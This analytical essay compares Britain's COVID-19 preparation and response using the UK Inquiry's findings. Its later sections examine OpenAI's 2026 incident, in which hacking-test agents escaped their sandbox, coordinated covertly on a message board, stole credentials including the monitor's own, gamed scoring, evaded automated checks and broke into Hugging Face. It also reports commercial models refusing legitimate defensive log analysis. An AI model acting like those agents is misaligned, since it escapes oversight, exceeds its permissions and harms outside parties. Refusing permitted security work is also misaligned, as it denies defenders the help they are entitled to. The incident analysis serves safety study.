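COVID-19 tested the same governments, and some of the same officials, on both preparing and responding. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, investigated the two separately. It reported on preparedness in July 2024 (Module 1) and on the main decisions of the pandemic in November 2025 (Module 2). Hallett concluded that Britain had been ill prepared, and she described its response as "too little, too late" (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025).

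Both reports are open to hindsight bias, but the Inquiry could compel people to hand over documents, and it obtained letters, minutes and emails written before anyone knew the outcome.

### Why Britain prepared for influenza

Before 2020 the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit in the Cabinet Office, assessed the risks of national emergencies. As Hallett (2024), in *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom*, explains, it did not try to describe every danger. It grouped similar dangers together and wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each group, meaning a challenging but plausible version of the event. Infectious diseases had two:

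| Assessment | Influenza pandemic | Other emerging disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 deaths, half the population ill | 200 deaths, 2,000 people ill |
| 2016 | 750,000 deaths, 30 million people ill | 101 to 1,000 deaths, 2,000 to 10,000 people ill |
| 2019 | 820,000 deaths, 32.8 million people ill | 200 deaths, 2,000 people ill |

Officials had good reasons to worry about influenza. It caused three pandemics in the twentieth century, from which they estimated a 3% chance of another in any year. Experts across the Western world considered it the greatest pandemic threat, and Hallett accepts that it still is.

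The problem lay in the other scenario, which officials based on the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease that killed 774 people worldwide. People with SARS rarely passed it on before they had symptoms, so isolating the sick was enough to stop it. In 2013 an expert committee told the health department that another new disease was likely to emerge, but that nobody could yet estimate its likelihood or impact more precisely. The department still used SARS as its only model. Planners therefore had scenarios for a national outbreak of a familiar disease and a small outbreak of an unfamiliar one, but none for a national outbreak of an unfamiliar disease.

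A rough calculation shows how much that left out. If officials had thought a coronavirus pandemic was a tenth as likely as an influenza pandemic, at 0.3% a year, but would kill as many people (820,000), its expected toll would have been about 2,500 deaths a year. The SARS-like scenario would have killed only 200 people a year even if it had happened every year.

Hallett lists five flaws in how officials assessed risk:

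1. They relied on a single scenario, pandemic influenza, and gave too much weight to its likelihood.
2. They planned to deal with the effects of the disease, not to stop it spreading.
3. They paid too little attention to how one emergency, or the response to it, could set off others.
4. They overlooked long-term risks such as poor public health, and many of the people a pandemic would hit hardest.
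5. They did not connect the assessment to what the country was able to do, such as testing people and tracing their contacts on a large scale.

Britain's only pandemic strategy, which the health department published in 2011, also had the second flaw. Its planners assumed that half the population would have symptoms and that, without effective treatment, 2.5% of those people would die. In a country of 67 million, that would be 837,500 deaths (67 million × 0.5 × 0.025). The planners thought they almost certainly couldn't stop a new virus on arrival, and aimed to "cope with" between 210,000 and 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks. When ministers later heard that Britain was well prepared, that meant it was prepared to cope with deaths on this scale.

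### Warnings inside the government

Some government departments told the Inquiry that COVID-19 was a "black swan", an event nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Hallett disagrees, and several documents from before 2020 support her:

- In 2010 Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to the previous year's swine flu pandemic, recorded unease that people might read a worst-case scenario as a prediction.
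- In 2013 Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the prime minister that officials made uneven use of the risk assessment in decisions about prevention. He repeated the point twice in 2014, and told the Inquiry that he had begun to sound "like a broken record".
- In 2016 health officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, in Exercise Alice. They asked for a study of South Korea's recent MERS outbreak and for a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation.
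- In July 2019 Patrick Vallance, who by then held Walport's post, warned the head of the Secretariat, Katharine Hammond, that its method did not capture how one risk could amplify another. Hammond agreed that this was worth exploring.

None of these people predicted a coronavirus pandemic in 2020, and the Inquiry had little reason to collect warnings about dangers that never came. But these people had identified several of the flaws Hallett later found, years in advance, and had told those responsible. Problems of organisation therefore seem to explain the failures better than a lack of foresight does.

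A shortage of staff explains part of the inaction. Hammond told the Inquiry that writing several pandemic scenarios would have taken more staff than the Secretariat had, and from 2018 the government moved many officials to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. But the shortage doesn't explain why the risk assessments repeatedly cited a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for that plan and never received one, and Hallett is not satisfied that it existed.

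### Groupthink and red teams

Hallett also blames groupthink, the tendency of close-knit groups to agree too readily and discourage doubt. She says advisers had too little freedom to dissent, and ministers heard too narrow a range of opinion and did not challenge the advice they received. Sally Davies, England's chief medical officer from 2010 to 2019, could not recall any debate about extending the 2011 strategy to other diseases. Jeremy Hunt, health secretary for nearly six of those years, could not recall anyone advising him to update it.

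Hallett recommends that each of the UK's four governments use red teams, groups whose job is to challenge the assumptions behind a plan. She wants their members to come from outside government and the civil service. Outsiders don't depend on the government for promotion, so they could have asked more freely why a pandemic strategy made so little attempt to stop the disease.

A red team of outsiders might have worked, depending on whom the government chose. Western pandemic experts mostly shared the planners' view of influenza, while someone who had fought SARS in Taiwan or MERS in South Korea would have been much more likely to object. Britain also had internal critics, but little changed after one of them, Walport, wrote to the prime minister, so a red team would also need someone with a duty to answer it.

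### January to March 2020

The first warning reached British officials early. According to the BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story*, a disease alert service reported on 2 January 2020 that 27 people in China had an unexplained viral pneumonia. The next day England's deputy chief medical officer, Jonathan Van-Tam, forwarded the report to the chair of the government's advisory group on new viruses. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) first met about the virus on 22 January, according to *Precautionary SAGE 1 minutes* (2020). Vallance attended, as did Chris Whitty, who had succeeded Davies as chief medical officer three months earlier.

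Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, soon calculated that about half the country would be infected in a year or so. He expected the national death rate to at least double and the health service to be completely overwhelmed. NHS Providers, which represents English health service organisations, reports these forecasts in its summary of his evidence to the Inquiry. Jeremy Farrar, then head of the research charity Wellcome, and Neil Ferguson, a disease modeller at Imperial College London, agreed with his reading of the data and said they had discussed it with Vallance and Whitty.

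Ministers did not respond to this with urgency. Hallett's *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* says all four governments knew that up to 80% of the population would be infected in the worst case, and it calls February 2020 "a lost month". The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report* says the Cabinet did not meet during the half-term break, and the prime minister, Boris Johnson, chaired none of that month's meetings of Cobra, the government's emergency committee.

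Some of the scientists' urgency seems not to have reached ministers. Woolhouse told the Inquiry that SAGE's minutes did not convey how serious the situation was, although he knew what Farrar and Ferguson thought. Minutes record what a committee agrees on, so they can easily leave out the alarm of a few members. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, also assured Downing Street that his department was managing the crisis effectively, and the Inquiry found those assurances unjustified. Garden Court North, a barristers' chambers that represented bereaved families, quotes Hallett's own words on this in *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes*.

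In *Core decision-making and political governance*, Hallett (2025) describes how David Crossman, the Scottish Government's chief scientist for health, played no part in the response until March. Crossman wasn't sure where he fitted into the advisory structure, and doubted that he "would have had much traction" if he had pressed his concerns harder. The obstacle was again organisational, though nobody can know whether his advice would have been good.

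Poor data mattered too. Vallance told a Cobra meeting in January that there was "limited evidence" of people spreading the virus without symptoms. That was true, but limited testing would have hidden any such spread. In mid-February England's public health agency could trace the contacts of only about five new cases a week. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* says decision-makers failed to see how far the virus had spread because testing and surveillance were limited. By 13 March it was clear that there were several times as many cases as they had thought, and that slowing the spread would not be enough to protect hospitals.

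The government then changed course quickly. On 16 March it advised people to keep their distance and to stay at home if anyone in their household was ill, and a week later it ordered a lockdown. This quick change suggests that better data would have led to better decisions, as the setting explanation predicts. However, Woolhouse had reached his conclusion weeks earlier with worse data.

### What a week's delay cost

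Hallett estimates that a lockdown one week earlier would have cut deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by 48%, or about 23,000. Those figures closely match the results of a model that Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial College published in 2021. They fitted it to data on deaths, hospital patients and test results, and ran it again with the lockdown a week earlier. Deaths in the first wave fell from 48,600 to 25,600 in the model.

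The model gave a 95% range of 15,900 to 38,400 deaths for the earlier lockdown, so it could have saved about 10,000 to 33,000 lives. That range covers uncertainty within the model but not the possibility that the model is wrong. For example, people might have obeyed a lockdown less readily when fewer had died. The statistician Simon Wood argued from the daily death figures that infections were probably already falling before 23 March, in which case the voluntary measures achieved more, and the legal order less, than the model implies.

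The timing makes it hard to blame all of the harm on judgement in March. If the government learned the true scale of the outbreak on 13 March and should have locked down on the 16th, it had three days to plan a lockdown, which it had never planned before. It could have had more time if it had built up testing before 2020 or acted on the January estimates.

### One scenario in both phases

Advice in 2020 still drew on the influenza scenario used in planning. On 10 February SAGE had a table comparing the worst case for influenza with the latest worst case for the new virus, which the government later published as *Influenza vs COVID planning assumptions, 10 February 2020* (2020). Planners were also using lessons from exercises in 2016, including one about an influenza pandemic. According to *COVID*, an article on the mistaken assumptions behind Britain's preparations, the worst case in early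 February was that 80% of the population would be infected, half of them with symptoms.

The danger still looked large under these assumptions. If 1% of those infected had died, the toll would have been 67 million × 0.8 × 0.01, or 536,000 deaths. But advisers inherited the 2011 influenza planners' belief that a new virus would spread through the population whatever anyone did. The planners thought a government could at best attempt mitigation, which means slowing the spread so that hospitals can cope. They did not mention suppression, which means reducing contact between people so much that cases fall.

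Hallett writes that the government virtually abandoned the 2011 strategy when the pandemic arrived. But the government's first approach was still to slow the spread, so it seems to have kept the assumption behind the strategy.

British officials failed to reclassify the disease. They had one category for diseases like SARS, which doctors can contain, and another for influenza, which they can't. Once the virus had escaped containment, it seemed to belong with influenza. It belonged in a third category, for diseases that have spread widely but that a government can still suppress, though with great hardship. By early March, falling case numbers in China had shown that this was possible. Like the refund responder in the invented shop, SAGE's members lacked the right category, but some of them had helped to draw up the existing ones.

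Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, examined SAGE's minutes and other documents in a 2021 article, "Science and policy in extremis". He argues that scientists should normally avoid recommending policies, so that voters can hold politicians responsible, but that they may do so in a grave emergency. He therefore doesn't fault SAGE for supporting a particular strategy, nor does he fault it for too little caution. He thinks its major mistake was relying too heavily on one set of worst-case assumptions.

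The official scenarios give some support to Birch. The 2019 risk assessment stated that the influenza scenario did not account for measures to fight the disease, because nobody could predict how well they would work. Although a hospital could use such a scenario to estimate how many beds it might need, a minister couldn't use it to judge whether closing schools would work better than isolating the sick, because it leaves out the effects of both policies.

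The advisers and their supporters reply that SAGE's job was to advise, while ministers had to weigh the science against everything else. Hallett partly agrees, and criticises the government for not giving SAGE clear objectives. Another defence is that officials had always described the worst case as a scenario and not a prediction, and that in early February there was little else to use. Vallance told the Inquiry that countries cannot keep a specific response ready for every eventuality, so they should build capabilities that are useful in many emergencies. Whitty "half" agreed that the planning had been wrong. He accepted that planners had not thought enough about stopping a pandemic, but thought it sensible to have a plan for when everything else fails. He had also worried about the harm that restrictions would do to poor and isolated people, and he conceded that, with hindsight, the first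 lockdown came a bit too late.

This is a good defence of the advice in early February, but it is weaker for early March, when advisers could see how quickly Italy's hospitals had filled and how far cases in China had fallen.

Hallett praises the quality and speed of SAGE's advice. She recommends recruiting its experts openly and giving Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland representation on it. Open recruitment should widen the range of opinion, but Birch's complaint would still apply if the new members all worked from the same scenario. Hallett's Module 1 recommendation that officials write several scenarios for each danger addresses that complaint more directly.

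### Did the same people do well at one task and badly at the other?

Several people had important roles before and during the pandemic. Whitty had been chief scientific adviser to the health department since January 2016, so he held that post when the department designed the 2019 influenza scenario. Hammond led the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 until August 2020. Ferguson had sat on government advisory groups about pandemic influenza and new viruses since 2008.

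None of them is a clear example of someone who was good at one task and bad at the other. Ferguson worked within the influenza-centred system for years, but he recognised the danger in January 2020, and his team's modelling in March helped change the policy. Vallance spotted a real flaw in the risk assessment in 2019. He heard the alarming estimates early in 2020, but the advice to ministers didn't change decisively until mid-March. The delay could reflect his judgement, the committee's judgement, or the way the committee reported its views.

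Vallance and Whitty are the closest thing to a controlled comparison, since they had much the same data and spoke several times a day. They told the Inquiry that they had agreed the vast majority of the time, but Vallance called Whitty "a delayer" in his diary. If two experts in the same setting consistently differ in how soon they want to act, the reason may be the experts themselves. But a diary entry is weak evidence, and Whitty's concern about the harm from restrictions could reflect different priorities as easily as different ability.

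Britain did badly at both preparing and responding, but this is at most weak evidence against the skill explanation, because the same influenza assumption and lack of testing contributed to both failures. Hallett was also judging institutions rather than individuals, and the committee documents she relied on rarely show who was right first.

### Did better-prepared countries have fewer deaths?

The best-known measure of preparedness is the Global Health Security Index, which two American organisations and the Economist Intelligence Unit published in October 2019. They gave each of 195 countries a score out of 100, based on 140 questions on topics such as laboratories, emergency plans and health care. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. New Zealand, which kept the virus out for much of the first two years, came 35th with 54.

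Early studies mostly found that countries with high preparedness scores did not have fewer deaths, and in some studies the best-prepared countries did worse. One of two biases that could explain this is undercounting, since countries with weak health systems miss many deaths. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated 14.9 million excess deaths (deaths from all causes above the expected number) in 2020 and 2021, while governments had reported only 5.4 million deaths from COVID-19.

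The other bias comes from age, since high-scoring countries tend to have older populations. Suppose the virus kills 0.1% of infected people under 65 and 5% of those over 65. If everyone is equally likely to catch it, a country where 20% of people are over 65 will lose about 1.1% of those infected, and one where 3% are over 65 will lose about 0.25%. The older country would have more than four times as many deaths per infection even if both governments responded equally well.

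Researchers who tried to correct for these biases still disagreed. A 2022 study in *The Lancet*, covering 177 countries up to September 2021, found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either the infection rate or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues reported in *BMJ Global Health* that countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths after adjusting for age and under-reporting, although the United States still did much worse than expected from its score. Several of Ledesma's co-authors had worked on the index.

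The *Lancet* researchers also adjusted for age, so age alone can't explain the disagreement. Part of the reason is probably that one study measured infections and fatality rates separately, while the other measured total excess deaths. Wealth complicates both results. Rich countries can afford good laboratories, which raise their scores, but they can also afford to pay people to stay at home, so a link between scores and survival might reflect money more than planning.

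Another limitation of the index is that a country can score well for having a plan, even if the plan rests on the wrong assumption. Hallett identifies this problem in Britain's case, writing that if somebody had asked what the country was prepared for, the only answer would have been that it was prepared to carry out the 2011 strategy.

These studies suggest at most that a country's preparations don't reliably predict how well it responds, much as Quarantelli thought. They compare countries and don't test whether individual planners make good responders.

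### Crimson Contagion

The United States had rehearsed a similar pandemic months before COVID-19. From January to August 2019, the federal health department ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion with other federal agencies and 12 states. In the scenario, tourists caught a new influenza virus in China and carried it home. The virus infected 110 million Americans, put 7.7 million in hospital and killed 586,000.

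The exercise exposed many of the problems that followed in 2020. A draft report from October 2019, which *The New York Times* published the following March, described confusion over which federal agency was in charge and trouble getting equipment to the states. American factories could not make enough masks and other protective equipment. Officials had about three months between that draft and the first American case. They could have settled who was in charge in that time, though they could not have built factories.

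Robert Kadlec, whose office ran the exercise, was still the health department's head of preparedness when COVID-19 arrived. The right department, and one of the people who had to respond, had therefore already thought about the problems a pandemic could cause. But laboratories already have tests for influenza, so rehearsing an influenza pandemic did little to prepare officials for an important problem in February 2020, when the first coronavirus test kits the federal government sent to the states were faulty.

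The Covid Crisis Group, 34 experts led by the historian Philip Zelikow, reached a similar conclusion in their 2023 book *Lessons from the Covid War*. They had hoped to prepare the way for a national commission, but Congress never created one. They argue that the United States had excellent science and plenty of warnings, but lacked institutions that could turn them into action. The Obama administration had left behind a playbook for new diseases. Zelikow objects that it listed questions for officials to ask but gave no instructions for doing what was needed, such as rapidly expanding testing. Such a failure falls between foresight and incident judgement, because it comes from not turning a known danger into tasks that people can practise.

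Politics had a large effect too. In a recorded interview on 7 February 2020, President Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus was deadlier than even severe influenza, while telling the public that it was under control. In March he told Woodward that he had wanted to play it down. Better foresight or a better diagnosis would not have solved that problem. The Covid Crisis Group blamed Trump for making matters worse, but thought the country would also have struggled under another president.

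One American doctor seems to have been good at both preparing for a pandemic and responding to one. Carter Mecher, an adviser at the Department of Veterans Affairs, had helped the Bush administration develop a plan in the mid-2000s for slowing a pandemic by closing schools and reducing contact before a vaccine was ready. In late January 2020 he emailed a group of experts that the outbreak would be bad however they looked at it, and in the following weeks he urged them to consider the same measures, though he had no authority to order them. Journalists found Mecher because he had been right, so his case can't show how common such people are.

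### Countries that responded better than they prepared

Norway's official pandemic commission reported in 2021 that the government had handled the pandemic well overall. It also found that the authorities had not prepared for a pandemic, even though they knew it was the most likely national crisis and potentially the most damaging. The government closed schools and many businesses on 12 March 2020, when the country had just recorded its first death.

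South Korea had learned from a recent failure. In 2015 MERS spread through its hospitals, infecting 186 people and killing 38, and the government was widely criticised as slow and secretive. It then changed the law so that regulators could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. In early February 2020, when the country had fewer than 20 known cases, regulators approved the first commercial test for the new virus. This favours the setting explanation, since South Korean officials had recently received harsh, clear feedback that British officials had not. British officials knew about the Korean outbreak from Exercise Alice, but reading about another country's failure evidently had less effect than experiencing one.

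The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the international response for the WHO, also described February 2020 as a lost month. It found that too many governments had waited to see what would happen even after the WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January. The delay was so common that the failings of particular British advisers can't be the whole explanation. Norway also waited through February, then acted early in its own epidemic. But it is rich and thinly populated, and its people have unusually high trust in their government, so its officials' judgement may deserve only part of the credit.

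## Why did OpenAI take weeks to recognise its 2026 agent incident?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got onto the internet without permission and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 20 July, a week after the break-in ended, OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. Some of its staff had seen agents do similar things in late May.

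On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report that sets out, often to the minute, what the agents did and what staff noticed. The test was ExploitGym, in which a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it without many of its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do. The model mainly responsible for the incident was a research prototype that the company never meant to release.

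### What staff saw, and when

Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had begun leaving messages for one another on its internal network. The technical report and a blog post from the same day, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describe six occasions on which people had some of the evidence in front of them:

| Date | What people noticed | What they did | Days before the 19 July alert |
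|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Nothing that ended the behaviour | 54 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop | 22 |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of a shared internal service | Took the service offline and rebuilt it; testing resumed on 7 July | 14 |
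| 17 July | Staff had learned of Hugging Face's announcement of a break-in | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected | 2 |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts | Began stopping the tests 5 hours and 34 minutes later | 0 |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Contacted Hugging Face and discovered the connection | – |

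The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July, so OpenAI had 46 days to act on the first observation and 14 to act on the June alert. The British government took 54 days from SAGE's first meeting about the new coronavirus to change course on 16 March 2020, but OpenAI only had to stop a test, whereas the government had to shut down a country.

The 54-day figure is approximate because OpenAI dates the May observation only to "around the same time" as other events on 26 May. Much of the agents' activity that month took place in training runs, not the July test, so the team had probably seen an example of the hazard rather than the start of the same incident. The figure also measures how long the company took to act on something a few employees knew, so it is weak evidence of how fast any of them could diagnose a problem.

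### The June decision

The staff on call on 27 June had a good innocent explanation for the activity, because agents taking a hacking test behave like hackers. The same activity would have been alarming almost anywhere else on the network. Responders worked out that it came from ExploitGym, and that the agents were using the message board and trying to move through the network. In Endsley's terms, they perceived these facts but didn't understand what they meant. They also missed one important fact. Agents had gained administrator control of the shared service on 26 June, and nobody discovered this until 5 July.

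Whether the advice was unreasonable depends partly on how often such tests set off the monitoring tool. If they did so every week and the alerts had never mattered, most people would have let the test continue. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often this happened, and the one alert that mattered is easier to pick out in hindsight.

However, stopping the test unnecessarily would have done much less harm than wrongly letting it continue. Suppose that stopping it would have lost a day of work, and that a break-in at another company would have set work back a month. Stopping would then have been worthwhile if the chance of a break-in was above about 3%. A month was too low an estimate, because OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. An on-call responder immediately sees the delay from stopping a colleague's test, but is unlikely to be thinking about the company's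 August training schedule.

OpenAI writes in its technical report that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its blog post it goes slightly further, admitting a mistake by writing that they "should have".

### The July repair

The responders who investigated the outage on 5 July did good security work. They found the unauthorised administrator access, took the service offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and OpenAI told the software's developer about the flaw the same day. Early attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt service failed, so anyone who checked on 6 July could have concluded that the repair had worked.

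Testing resumed on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon.

This closely resembles the case of the responder at the invented shop, who reversed a software update and expected refunds to fall. Repairing a flaw is the right response if the flaw is the problem, but it only delays a large number of agents that look for ways around every obstacle and tell one another what they find. OpenAI's responders needed to reclassify the event from a software vulnerability to a pattern of behaviour in the model. The evidence for doing so was on the message board, which the rebuild happened to wipe.

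OpenAI writes that the board's existence and the importance of the messages "were not apparent" to the leaders of the July response. But on-call staff had traced an alert to the same board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. The people who had the contrary evidence were apparently not the ones diagnosing the incident, so fixation doesn't seem to be the main problem.

Someone who trains models might also have seen a danger that a security engineer would miss. The prototype had been in training while the message board was open, and OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around their limits. Cutting off access is normally enough to stop a human intruder, but a model that has learned a habit in training still has it after the responders rebuild the service, and will probably try again. An alignment researcher who heard about the messages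 on 5 July would have had reason to object to restarting the tests two days later.

### Six hours on a Sunday

The monitoring tool raised its next alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, just after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. That was quick compared with the previous 54 days, and it suggests that the company could act once it took an event seriously.

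The alert was also easier to judge than the earlier ones. It concerned unusual use of internal accounts, which security teams see often and treat as a sign of stolen credentials. The innocent explanation that had seemed adequate in June was much weaker by then, because responders had found an administrator-level break-in on 5 July. So the different responses in June and July may have had more to do with the evidence than with who was on duty. OpenAI has not named the staff involved or described their backgrounds, and some of the same people may have worked on both alerts.

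Software agents can do a lot in six hours. At 14:43, while people were investigating, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. At 16:48, one of them created an administrator account, which responders deleted eight hours later. At 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began, the agents solved one of the test's tasks in the way its designers had intended.

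OpenAI took even longer to stop everything. It had blocked new ExploitGym tests by 20 July, and on 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work using the prototype's family of models. Six days later, it found and shut down one more version.

The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at weekends, the outage began on American Independence Day, and most of the break-in at Hugging Face happened on a Saturday and Sunday. Companies usually have fewer specialists available at weekends and on holidays. But weekend staffing can't explain the missed chance on 26 May, which was a Tuesday.

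### How Hugging Face recognised the intrusion

Hugging Face was much quicker to cut the agents off after they broke in. By OpenAI's timeline, the agents first obtained Hugging Face's internal data at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts their last action about 58 hours later, at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut network access.

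Hugging Face's incident was easier to recognise, because its security team had no innocent explanation for a stranger running commands on its servers. OpenAI had asked its agents to hack things, so signs of hacking could look to its staff like part of the assigned work.

Hugging Face also had trouble connecting the signs of the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits a system in which a language model sorts through security alerts, and says that connecting several of these alerts revealed the intrusion. According to noze, the later technical timeline is more critical and says that several security tools had picked up signs of the attack, but nobody raised their severity as they should have, so the signs were not connected while the attack was under way. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes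 on any day of the week.

AI made more difference to the investigation that followed. The agents had left a log of more than 17,000 actions, far too many for people to read quickly. Hugging Face ran its own AI agents over the whole log to rebuild the order of events, list the credentials the intruders had touched and separate real damage from decoys. It estimates that this took hours instead of days. The analysis also found more than a basic search of the logs, which noze reports turned up only a quarter of the stolen secrets because the intruders had encoded their messages.

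Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they treated a request to examine an attack like a request to carry one out. noze names Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable among these models. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on the company's own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that responders shouldn't assume their tools will work on real attack material. A team can discover this problem in an exercise if the logs are realistic.

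If AI can read 17,000 log entries in an afternoon, human responders need less patience with logs and more skill at interpreting the results. Hugging Face's analysis did not reveal who was behind the attack. The company correctly concluded that autonomous AI agents had carried it out, and noted that the industry had been forecasting such attacks. But it assumed an ordinary attacker using either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or a freely available one. Other people's forecasts had led Hugging Face to a nearly correct explanation. Neither it nor OpenAI seems to have considered that the attack might be a test that had escaped from an AI company, and on 17 July OpenAI staff wrote to ask whether OpenAI was among the victims.

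OpenAI and Hugging Face each had half of the explanation, and they found the connection almost by accident, through a routine request. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that on 20 July OpenAI's responders asked Hugging Face to help revoke some credentials they had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them. Its investigators had also found the address of one of OpenAI's internal services.

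### What outsiders could check

Most of what is known about OpenAI's decisions comes from OpenAI itself, which has an interest in presenting its staff as reasonable people facing something unprecedented. But it hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its findings, and it let in investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI.

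That review is useful but contains little about human judgement because, as its title indicates, it covers the agents and not the staff. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research describe working at OpenAI's premises for six days in total. Redwood gives the dates they covered as 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out both the May observation and the July alert.

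Their findings show how much there was to notice. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, 70,000 messages and about 700 agents that joined the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the tasks, and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that it would accept those answers, which is a form of reward gaming.

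The agents also made little effort to hide from people. Investigators found that the agents evaded automated checks but worried less about humans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. In reasoning that OpenAI later published, one agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then carried on. Anyone who had read a few dozen of these messages in early July would not have needed rare insight to see that something was wrong.

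Cotra had foreseen in 2021 that models might learn to flatter people, but the incident surprised her too, as she wrote in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence. Foreseeing one kind of hazard evidently doesn't prevent surprise at another, even when both involve models gaming their rewards. Her work on the incident was also a reconstruction of events after they had ended, which is neither foreseeing a hazard nor managing a live incident.

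Reuters reported some details of the incident before OpenAI did. In July, anonymous sources told Reuters that OpenAI ran many tests at once, which made them hard for staff to monitor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*. They also described agents leaving notes on how to escape OpenAI's controls, and earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected. Security Affairs' *Reuters* notes that Reuters could not confirm a link between those events and the attack. Reuters also reported that the two companies had not been in contact before 20 July, which conflicts with OpenAI's later statement that it wrote to the other company on 17 July.

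In September Reuters reported that outside researchers had found OpenAI agents were taking over Hugging Face accounts and looking for weaknesses in the site as early as May, according to CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026). OpenAI's August report had mentioned agents using other people's Hugging Face accounts in May, but described this as separate work with no known link to the July break-in. There may have been no causal link, but anyone who had seen agents from one project trying to get into Hugging Face in May would still have had good reason to watch for agents from other projects doing the same.

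Outsiders may eventually learn more, because Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and 15 states have told it to preserve documents. European law requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but The Next Web points out that the duty begins when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the prototype. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. To explain the delay, these researchers would need access to staff messages as well as the agents' logs.

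### Missing expertise or slow escalation?

OpenAI says the delay arose because agents can behave in new ways that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", and recognising such behaviour can require specialists in alignment, safety, security and the later stages of training. On this account, the security staff lacked some of the expertise they needed, and the company had no reliable way to bring in the people who had it.

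Some security engineers think the incident was less exotic than this suggests. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026), the security engineer Marius Horatau calls it a major failure of security operations. He argues that OpenAI took a model trained to find vulnerabilities and put it in an environment that wasn't built for hostile code, although engineers have known for decades to assume that a sealed environment will eventually fail. If Horatau is right, the staff on call in June already had the expertise they needed, because agents moving through the company's network during a hacking test are a reason to stop the test, whatever their motives.

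Both views seem partly right, but about different dates. An ordinary security rule would have been enough to stop the test on 27 June. On 5 July, responders followed ordinary security practice, but they also needed to know how training shapes a model's behaviour.

OpenAI did employ people with that knowledge. It had published the boat-racing agent example in 2016, and by 2026 it was using automated monitors to read the written reasoning of many of its models for signs of cheating. Those monitors covered many training runs and most internal coding work. People at OpenAI had therefore foreseen this kind of behaviour and built a detector for it, but the company had not used it on the tests in this incident, in which agents were practising how to break into computers.

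OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, since the company improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident. Even if it is accurate, a day's warning is far less than the 46 days the May observation gave.

The organisational explanation therefore fits best. Before the break-in, three groups at OpenAI each knew part of what was happening. The team in May knew agents could reach the internet, the on-call staff in June knew agents were cooperating during a hacking test, and the responders in July knew agents had taken administrator control of a shared service. Any two of these facts would have been alarming together. OpenAI concedes that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs contributed to the incident, and it has since rewritten its rules on who must respond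 and who can stop a test.

The June decision is the main problem with this explanation. The people on call had a lot of evidence and still advised against stopping the test, so the failure was at least partly one of judgement. They might have advised differently if they had known about the internet access in May. It is unclear whether they could have stopped the test themselves or could only advise.

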